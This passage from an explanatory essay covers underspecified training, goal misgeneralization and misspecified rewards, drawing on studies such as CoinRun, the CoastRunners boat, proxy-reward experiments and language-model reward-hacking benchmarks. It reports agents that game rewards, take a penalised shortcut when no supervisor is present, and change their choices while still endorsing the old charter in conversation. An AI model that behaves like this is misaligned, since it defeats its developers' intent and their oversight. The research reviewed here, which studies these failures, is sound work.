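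Zhao and colleagues also studied pretrained models. Because training one dozens of times from scratch costs too much, they reset the final attention layer and the output layer of the Qwen2.5 models with 80 different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One scored near 0% because its answers were not in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all learned the format.

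Whether two models count as equally good depends on which scores the developer checks. The language-modelling losses of these runs formed a single cluster, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have thought the runs interchangeable. A held-out set of multiple-choice questions would have shown the difference.

Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The larger models' predictions converged again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. But models can agree on average over ordinary text and still disagree in unusual situations. The cost of pretraining also keeps most such studies small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining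 runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters.

Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than pretraining, and its results can still depend on the random seed in large models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. They tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and only two showed the effect consistently across seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a milder case. With the same instruction data and three seeds, some measures of cognitive bias were near zero for one seed and much higher for another, while scores on a general knowledge test varied somewhat less.

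### When the best model in training is the wrong one

A model can also fail in deployment because its training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure and give the example of a skin lesion classifier that came to rely on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so the most accurate predictor on these photographs has to use the ink. That predictor is the wrong one for a clinic where the software is used before any doctor has marked the lesion.

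Suppose a classifier can reach 85% accuracy using only the look of the lesion, and 95% using the ink as well. A classifier that ignores the ink then scores ten points lower in validation, which puts it outside F* under any sensible tolerance. More photographs from the same clinics would only give more evidence that the ink is useful. The developer has to change the data and accept a lower score on the original photographs.

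Correcting an underspecified pipeline need not cost anything in validation, because some member of F* already does what the developer wants.

D'Amour and colleagues use variation between reruns to tell the two problems apart. Identically trained models should all show the same defect if the data favour one wrong solution, and should differ if the data favour none. The inference from differing models is sound, because when two reruns score equally well but behave differently, the training score cannot have determined their behaviour. But reruns can all fail in the same way even when the data do not favour that failure, as happened with some agents trained on video games.

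### From wrong predictions to wrong goals

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained on correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues define it for agents trained to maximize a reward R. In a changed environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little of R because it appears to optimize a different reward R′. They point out that this can happen even if the developer specified R perfectly. It therefore differs from exploiting a flawed reward, where the agent scores well on the reward it was given.

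The definition has to distinguish capable pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, so Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over the possible rewards. In the second, the agent follows a fixed rule from observations to moves without any goal, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over the possible rules. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

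They checked this on a small grid by computing the negative logarithm of each probability. A lower figure means a better explanation. For paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the explanation with a goal scored 14.1 and the one without scored 30. For paths that wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so the method correctly classed the wandering as incompetence. The computation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so in their video games they had to infer the goal from what the agents did.

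In CoinRun, one of those games, the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and as long as it lay at the right-hand end of every level, an agent earned full reward whether it had learned to get the coin, run right or reach the end wall.

The agent had two components, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest. A single training run had produced an actor and a critic that resolved the same ambiguity differently.

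Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels mostly stopped training from producing agents that always run right, even though this behavior lost them very little reward. Such an agent, if it reached the end of every level, would average a reward of 9.8 in training instead of 10, even if it missed every randomly placed coin. A developer with a tolerance of 2% would still count it as a member of F*, so training can respond to differences in reward that a developer would dismiss as noise.

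Variety was less effective in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, possibly because an agent can still do well by heading for the corner first and then looking for the cheese.

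In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines but correct generalization if the designer wanted yellow things, and the agent's training fits both intentions equally well.

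Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this experiment. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear in about half of the mazes they sampled and the gem in only about 20%. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect trials in which the agent could not see the red line. In their simpler maze, both objects stayed visible, and most of 100 agents that differed only in their seed still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

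With a green line in place of the red one, many of the agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. This is probably because an image file stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that relied on the green channel would then follow the green line. The apparent general preference for colour over shape was at least partly an arbitrary choice of channel, which would explain why changing the seed could reverse it.

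### What the data leave open and what the pipeline leaves open

Changing seeds may not reveal underspecification, as the CoinRun agents show. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents' misbehaviour was consistent across seeds. A developer who retrained the agent ten times would probably find that all ten run to the right, with nothing to suggest a problem. If the developer then noticed that they all ignore a moved coin, the shared defect would look like a structural failure.

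An agent that goes to the coin wherever it is would have earned full reward on every original level, and the agents trained with a few randomly placed coins show that this kind of network can learn to do this. The original training data were therefore consistent with more than one goal, and inductive bias led the agents to learn the same one every time.

A task can be underspecified by the data or by the pipeline. It is underspecified by the data if the model class contains models that do equally well on the training distribution but behave differently in the new situations. It is underspecified by the pipeline if repeated runs of the whole procedure, with the seed and other arbitrary details free to vary, return models that differ in this way. A task underspecified by the pipeline is always underspecified by the data, but the converse does not hold, because inductive bias can lead every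 run to the same one of the equally good models.

| | Could a model that behaves as intended score as well in training? | Do reruns behave alike in new situations? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural failure | No | Yes | Classifier that relies on ink |
| Only the data leave it open | Yes | Yes | CoinRun |
| The pipeline leaves it open too | Yes | No | Question rules, with mixed training data |

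Pipeline underspecification in the strict sense is the bottom row. When Langosco and colleagues call their games underspecified, they mean the data. The top-shelf robot belongs in the bottom row only if another seed, or some equally arbitrary change, would have produced a robot that looks for red. If every run produces a top-shelf robot, it belongs with CoinRun. Nobody can tell which of these cases applies from a single robot.

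The same ambiguous examples can end up in either of the lower rows, depending on the rest of the pipeline. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models on the question task with 50 seeds. The questions always fitted both rules, and every model scored 100% on held-out data. The researchers varied only a side task, in which the models copied statements unchanged. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn sentence, none of the 50 models learned the correct rule. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured it. With some mixtures of the two, the runs that settled down ended at either 0% or 100%, while others kept switching between the rules. Copying a statement does not show how to form a question, so the examples still fitted both rules, but the side task changed which rule the models tended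 to learn.

Earlier training can similarly influence which rule a model learns when its fine-tuning data fit more than one. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, fine-tuned the language model GLM-4.5-Air to choose ships' crews for trading runs. In all 8,192 examples, the most profitable crew was also the one a written charter required. Before fine-tuning, one copy of the model had trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. When the researchers later made the charter and profit conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

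As in CoinRun, a few examples that separated the goals had a large effect. The researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite aim. The first copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second copy's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. But in conversation the charter-trained model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer could not have discovered the change by asking it. The training method also mattered. In another model, charter documents had a much weaker effect when reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced learning from example answers.

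If inductive bias settles what the data leave open, a developer might be able to predict the result. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach an object such as a red cross, trained many of them to reach a second object, and then tested which object the agents chose from a pair. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw in their maze. Agents still preferred features of the first object after training on the second. A model with 57 fitted parameters predicted the agents' choices fairly well from a description of their training, and it still worked for agents trained on two objects when it was fitted only to agents trained on one. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so their results do not show how much of an agent's preference would remain if its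 training were repeated with a different seed.

The difference between the two lower rows determines whether retraining is worth trying. If 30% of seeds lead to the intended goal, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one good model, which the developer can identify with a stress test. If every seed leads to the same wrong goal, as in CoinRun, more runs won't help, and the developer has to change the data or the inductive bias.

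A handful of reruns is also weak evidence that a pipeline is consistent. If one seed in ten leads to different behaviour, there is a 59% chance that five reruns will all behave the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ten reruns would have had about a 2% chance of producing such an agent.

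Moving the coin exposes the CoinRun problem with a single agent and a few levels, but someone has to think of that test. Comparing reruns requires less of the developer, who can notice that two models disagree without knowing which is right. The comparison still has to include an input on which the models differ. Most of the 100 maze agents agreed about the red line, and a green line was needed to show that they had learned different things.

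## Rewards that score the wrong thing

New seeds or more varied scenes would not have helped the any-box robot, because its reward gave a point for any box.

Suppose that every second of delay takes 1% off the value of that point. A blue box three seconds away is then worth 0.97 and the red box eight seconds away is worth 0.92, so training favours the blue box although the developer wants the red one. A reward is misspecified if it reverses at least one pair of behaviours in this way. Let J_train(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the training reward, and J_int(π) its value by the developer's own intention. The reward is misspecified if there are two policies π and π′ such that

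J_train(π) > J_train(π′) but J_int(π) < J_int(π′).

Giving 100 points for the red box instead of 1 point is not a mistake, because only the order in which the reward ranks outcomes matters. The right order depends on what the developer intends, so if the goal were just to empty the rack quickly, the reward for any box would be fine.

### Two other meanings of "misspecified"

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no member of the model class matches the process behind the data, as when an epidemic model has no term for catching the disease twice. Similarly, no policy available to a warehouse robot with a black-and-white camera could pick out a box by its redness, however good the reward. The any-box robot's model class, by contrast, did contain a policy that fetches red boxes, but the reward steered training away from it.

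Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study another kind of error. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. For example, a developer could record which boxes an experienced worker picks and infer what the worker values. This requires a behavioural model f, which states how a person with a given reward would act. If the worker's true reward is R* and the worker actually behaves according to a different rule g, the algorithm settles on a reward R_H for which

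f(R_H) = g(R*).

The behavioural model is misspecified if f ≠ g. A common choice for f is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the worker takes a red box over a blue one three times out of four. Then e^(βΔ) = 3, where Δ is red's value minus blue's, so βΔ is about 1.10. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 infers that red is worth 1.10 more than blue. If the worker's β is 2, the true difference is 0.55. The algorithm overestimates the difference but ranks the boxes correctly, so a robot trained on the inferred values would still fetch the red box.

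Other errors in f do more damage. If the worker grabs the nearest box out of habit, an algorithm that assumes every choice reflects value will give the nearest box the highest reward. A wrong model of human behaviour can therefore produce a misspecified reward, but it doesn't always. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all policies as the true one does or, by a looser standard, has the same best policies. They doubt that a behavioural model can ever be free of error outside narrow domains. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) therefore studies how close the inferred reward stays to the true one when the model is somewhat wrong.

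### When a simpler reward is safe

Developers often train on a proxy, a reward used in place of the true one because it is easier to measure or write down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is the same condition as above, with the true reward standing for the developer's intention.

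In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. One proxy reward gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and another gives a point for the attic alone.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
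| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The other proxy never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the owner, though it sometimes gives them equal scores when the owner prefers one, as with cleaning two rooms and cleaning all three.

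Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large they are. A proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These safe cases depend on the robot having only eight policies. Suppose it can also act at random, and it cleans all three rooms on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth. It averages 2.7 under the true reward and 1.8 under the attic-and-bedroom proxy. A robot that cleans just the attic and bedroom every day gets 2 under both, so it scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true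 reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and each reward sets its own weights. If the two sets of weights rank policies differently at all, some small change in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds if the comparison is limited to policies that score close to the best on the proxy.

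Taken literally, this makes almost every practical reward misspecified, much as "bring the red box" would be underspecified if it had to cover fire alarms. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even though its reward would rank that below clean plates. They suggest ignoring reversals where the true values differ by very little, and giving more weight to policies that training is likely to encounter. It seems sensible to do both, and to call a reward misspecified in practice only if training could plausibly lead to the worse behaviour and the difference matters.

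*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the robot's current behaviour, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. A developer can then ask whether optimizing the proxy would make things worse, without comparing every pair of policies.

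### From a boat race to language models

A well-known example of a misspecified reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. Its developers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

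Rewarding an agent for progress along the way, known as reward shaping, can make a task easier to learn. As DeepMind (2020) explained, shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the developer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance covered so far, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 1, a boat that returns to its starting point gains no shaping reward overall, because the increases and decreases in potential cancel out. The points in CoastRunners did not cancel out in this way, so the boat earned more with every lap of the lagoon.

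Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit wrong rewards more. They built nine proxy rewards across four simulations: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mostly varying model size, and measured the true reward separately. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly as larger models switched to a different kind of behaviour.

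In one traffic case, the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured a high average speed. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car before it could merge. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped car made no progress. In the COVID case, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, and the larger model imposed them before the public could see much sign of infection.

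Some of the proxies did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, though the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. Only one of the four proxies that gave the right considerations the wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five that replaced a consideration, left one out or measured it in too few places. Pan and colleagues chose the nine cases, so these counts don't estimate how often wrong rewards cause harm.

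Whether the proxy in the insulin case was wrong depends on whose intention counts. It measured the patient's health risk, which would be the correct reward for a patient who cared only about health. The "true" reward was the expected cost to a patient who could not easily afford treatment. Larger models reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices that Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, an avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger models' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented.

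Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted for language models the small grid environments that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) introduced in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In these environments, the agent receives a visible reward, and a hidden score measures what the researchers want. In the boat race, the agent is rewarded for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The 7-billion and 14-billion models learned to step on and off a single arrow. They reached about 22 on the visible reward but ended near 0 on the hidden score, which has a maximum of about 50. Before training, the models scored poorly on both, with no such gap.

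Completing laps earns more visible reward than this loop does. A larger model that completed laps without any training on the task averaged 24.1 on the visible reward and 48.4 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as the best policy and blame poor exploration, since the trained models never tried it. But the reward is still misspecified, because the loop earns much more of it than behaviour that gets further round the track. GPT-5-mini, for example, got further than the loop without training on the task, but averaged 9.4 on the visible reward and 12.7 on the hidden score. The reward can therefore mislead a training process that never finds lap completion.

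The prompts also left out the goal. When the researchers told one untrained model to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. So some of the untrained models' failures came from the instruction rather than from any reward.

In another of their environments, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe detour, though the designers want the agent to take the detour. A hidden score counts the penalty whether or not a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score.

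*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on tasks closer to ordinary work, in which they run code and edit files. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero did substantially more reward hacking than DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained with less reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking, though a single pair of models is not enough to estimate by how much.

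### What a reward leaves out

An instruction can omit something and leave the reader to fill it in, but a reward function assigns a number to every state and action, including those that training never reaches. If a developer rewards deliveries and forgets about a vase, a delivery that breaks the vase earns as much as one that leaves it standing. If faster deliveries earn more and the vase is on the shortest path, breaking it earns more than going around it.

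Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot in this position with a human contractor. The contractor is paid for each box moved across a room and walks around the vase even though the agreement doesn't mention it. As with the rotten peas, the agreement has an implied term, and the contractor expects to be blamed or billed for any damage. The robot's reward contains no such term. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning as "indifferent to anything left out inadvertently".

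Leaving something out of a reward does damage when it competes with something the reward counts. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a world with limited resources where a person values several attributes and the proxy reward includes only some of them. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy reward.

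One of their examples is a content feed whose designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the feed starts with high diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
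|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Possible midpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first, so a developer who checked at the midpoint would think the proxy was working. The theorem doesn't apply where the attributes don't compete. For example, repainting the ceiling wouldn't increase a delivery robot's reward if that reward doesn't depend on the ceiling's colour.

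Developers also knowingly leave things out of a reward because they cannot measure them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, which can feasibly be rewarded for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but is hard to reward for making room for other drivers. They draw on an economic argument for paying teachers a fixed salary, because a bonus for test scores would take time away from creative problem-solving. By the same reasoning, a developer may get better driving overall by weakening the reward for arriving quickly.

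A system can sometimes make up for omissions in a reward, but only if it treats the reward more like an instruction, as incomplete evidence about what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues built an algorithm that looks for further evidence in the room. People have already been acting there, so the room's state reflects some of their preferences. An intact vase, for example, suggests that they have taken care not to break it.

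### Misspecification without underspecification

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states that goal misspecification is "often due to under-specification". Whether this is true depends on which of the paper's two definitions of goal misspecification applies. In the summary, goal misspecification occurs when a goal has several interpretations and the AI may pursue it in a way nobody intended. The claim is then true but uninformative, because a goal with several interpretations is already underspecified. The later discussion defines goal misspecification as a training objective that fails to capture people's intentions. This is reward misspecification, and the claim is then about its causes.

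A reward function can't leave a choice open the way an instruction can, because it either ranks one behaviour above another or scores them equally. But the developer's description of the task may be incomplete before anyone turns it into numbers. If a developer describes the task as "move the boxes" and rewards exactly that, anything the description left out has no effect on the reward. A robot that breaks a vase while moving the boxes then scores the same as one that moves them without breaking it.

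Some rewards are wrong for reasons other than an incomplete description. OpenAI's developers knew that they wanted the boat to finish the race, but they wrongly assumed that the score would measure this. A developer can also list every relevant consideration but give one of them too little weight. An algorithm that infers a reward from a worker's behavior can get it wrong by treating a habit as a preference.

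Bengio and colleagues illustrate misspecification with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish misstates what he wanted, but it leaves little unspecified, since "everything" includes his food and his daughter. Similarly, someone might ask to "find me all users" when they want only those aged 18 to 34. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, which is a good reason to expect omissions. This does not show that omissions cause most misspecified rewards, and they give no count of cases that would show it.

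An agent given an underspecified instruction can notice the gap and ask the user, but an agent that only maximizes a reward has no reason to ask about the vase, because the reward already scores every outcome.

### Rewards that depend on the instruction

Because the reward r(s, a, u) depends on the instruction u, it can be right for one instruction and wrong for another. A warehouse robot's reward based only on which box arrives is correct for "bring the red box" but not for "bring the red box gently", since throwing the box across the room earns the same reward as carrying it carefully. The developer has to compare the reward's ranking of behaviors with the intended ranking separately for each instruction.

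The any-box reward is the same for every instruction, so the robot learns to ignore what the user says. A reward that depends on the instruction in the wrong way can instead teach the robot to misread instructions. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps two colour codes, so that the robot earns its point for bringing the blue box when told "bring the red box", and vice versa. The robot will learn to fetch the wrong box reliably. Describing the red box more exactly would not help, because the user could get it only by asking for the blue one.

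OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case in ChatGPT. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this style. It later compared outputs for the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The models in effect learned that being nerdy meant talking about goblins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

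OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy instruction, but during training, mentions of goblins also became more common without that instruction, at nearly the same relative rate. Some of the models' outputs also went into later training data, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. An instruction can sometimes mask the effect of a bad reward, but the user or developer has to know what to forbid.

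### Eight combinations

Instruction underspecification, pipeline underspecification and reward misspecification can each occur with or without the others. The four-box robot example can illustrate every combination. The instruction is always "bring the red box". It is clear if the rack holds one red box on a random shelf, and underspecified if all four boxes are red and the user wants a particular one.

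| Instruction open? | Pipeline open? | Reward wrong? | Training | Chance of the right box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Red box on every shelf, a point only for red | 100% |
| Yes | No | No | Red box on every shelf, a point only for red | 25% |
| No | Yes | No | Red box always on top, a point only for red; some seeds learn "red" and others "top" | 100% or 25%, depending on the seed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Red box always on top, a point only for red; some seeds learn "red" and others "top" | 25% |
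| No | No | Yes | A point for any box, gripper starts at every height; all seeds learn "nearest" | 25% |
| Yes | No | Yes | A point for any box, gripper starts at every height; all seeds learn "nearest" | 25% |
| No | Yes | Yes | A point for any box, gripper always starts by the bottom shelf; some seeds learn "nearest" and others "bottom" | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A point for any box, gripper always starts by the bottom shelf; some seeds learn "nearest" and others "bottom" | 25% |

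In the rows with a wrong reward, the red box appears on every shelf in training, as it did for the original any-box robot. If the gripper always starts by the bottom shelf, the nearest box is always the bottom one, so a policy that picks the nearest box and a policy that picks the bottom box both earn full reward. They choose different boxes in a warehouse where the gripper starts higher up. A developer who noticed the disagreement would not find a good robot by trying more seeds, because neither policy looks for red. Trying more seeds would work in the earlier case, where the red box was always on top and only red earned a point.

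## Unclear instruction or wrongly learned interpretation

Anyone can tell whether "bring the red box" is clear by counting the red boxes on the warehouse rack. It is much harder to tell why a language model given several pages of text did something the user didn't want. The user may have left the task underspecified, or training may have taught the model to misinterpret clear instructions. The two look alike from outside because in both cases the model competently follows an interpretation the user did not intend.

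### Interpreters that agree in training

A modern robot or language model learns from examples how to link instructions to goals, along with everything else it learns, rather than being programmed with a list of these links. We can write the link as a function h, the interpreter, which takes an instruction u and its context c and returns a goal h(u, c), the system's interpretation of the instruction.

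Training may fail to settle h, as it may fail to settle anything else a network learns. There can be an h₁ and an h₂ such that

h₁(u, c) = h₂(u, c) for every instruction and context in training, but

h₁(u\*, c\*) ≠ h₂(u\*, c\*) for some new instruction u\* in context c\*.

A new instruction can be clear even if the system learned the wrong way to interpret such instructions during training. A competent reader can check whether the instruction is clear without knowing anything about that training.

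Suppose a warehouse robot trains on two kinds of instruction. Some name a colour, and in those scenes the red box is always on the top shelf, the blue box on the second, the green on the third and the yellow on the fourth. Others name a shelf, and in those scenes all the boxes are plain cardboard. The robot could learn "red" as a colour or as another way to say "on the top shelf", and likewise for the other three colour words. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible interpreters that agree on every training instruction. If the developer adds scenes with the red box on other shelves, the 8 interpreters that take "red" to mean "on the top shelf" no longer fit the training data. The other 8 still do, although a real network might also learn from the new scenes that the other three words name colours.

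A user with a shuffled rack, where the red box is on the third shelf, asks for the red box. The instruction is clear, but half of the original 16 interpreters send the robot to the top shelf. If the user rewords it as "the box on the third shelf", all 16 send the robot to the right place, because the cardboard boxes left only one way to learn the shelf words.

### Ten sums and a written rule

The warehouse robot finished training before the user spoke to it. Training and instruction are harder to distinguish when a prompt includes worked examples, which a language model can imitate without any change to its weights.

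Shah and colleagues tried this in 2022 with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters that is now several generations old. The model had to work out sums such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values. If the user gave −3 for j and 6 for o, the correct answer was −3. The prompt contained ten example conversations, each about a sum with exactly two unknowns, and a written rule to give the value of the expression "when the values of all variables are known".

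The researchers then gave Gopher sums with zero to three unknowns. It handled one and three unknowns well, although the examples included neither. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" After the user told it that 6 was 6, it gave the correct answer, 8.

At least three rules fit the ten examples, and they differ in how many questions the model should ask:

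| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about each unknown, but always ask something | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What Gopher typically did | 1 or more | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour with one and three unknowns rules out the second rule. Only a sum without unknowns can distinguish the first rule from the third, and on such sums Gopher followed the third. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization. The intended goal was to compute the answer after asking as few questions as possible, but Gopher pursued the goal of asking the user at least one question and then computing the answer.

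The prompt is a sound instruction, but its ten examples are a poor training set. The prompt passes the competent-reader test. The examples alone would probably be enough for a person, since nobody needs to ask what 6 is, and the written rule removes any doubt. But the number of unknowns never varies across the examples, just as the coin never moved in CoinRun's original levels.

This makes it harder to find the cause by trying repairs. In the warehouse, the user could describe the box more exactly or the developer could retrain the robot, and whichever repair worked pointed to the cause. Here, an eleventh example with no unknowns would make both the instruction more explicit and the training data more varied. If Gopher then answered 8 straight away, nobody could tell which change had helped. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the same examples and adding an explicit rule, such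 as "If there are no letters, answer at once."

Neither edit would change Gopher's pretraining, which had already determined how much weight it gives a written rule relative to a pattern in ten examples. A model with different pretraining might have answered 8 to the same prompt. This weighting is part of a model's interpreter h, which seems the best place to locate the failure. The written instructions were clear about what Gopher should do, but its learned way of combining them with the examples led it to do something else.

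### What rewording can show

The natural way to test whether an instruction caused a failure is to reword the instruction more clearly, keep the model, its tools and the situation fixed, and see whether the failure goes away. This rewording test takes little effort and requires no access to the model's weights or training data.

If the failure disappears, the model was able to do what the user wanted, and its behavior depended on the wording. This rules out a policy that ignores its instructions, like that of the first top-shelf robot. The original wording may still have been clear, as the example of the robot with 16 possible interpreters shows.

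If rewording the prompt fixes a model's behavior, that is not evidence against goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, and they count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, quickly brings out good performance. Rewording the prompt may well fix a model whose goal has misgeneralized.

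If the failure persists with a more exact instruction, the wording was not the whole cause. The model may be pursuing a wrong goal, but it may also lack the necessary skill, or the new sentence may have had little effect because it was deep inside a long prompt. The original instruction may still have been unclear. For example, if all four boxes are red and the robot always goes to the top shelf, a more exact description won't help, even though the original instruction was underspecified.

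The result of the test therefore needs to be combined with a judgement about whether a competent reader would have understood the original:

| | A competent reader would get the original right | A competent reader could not |
|---|---|---|
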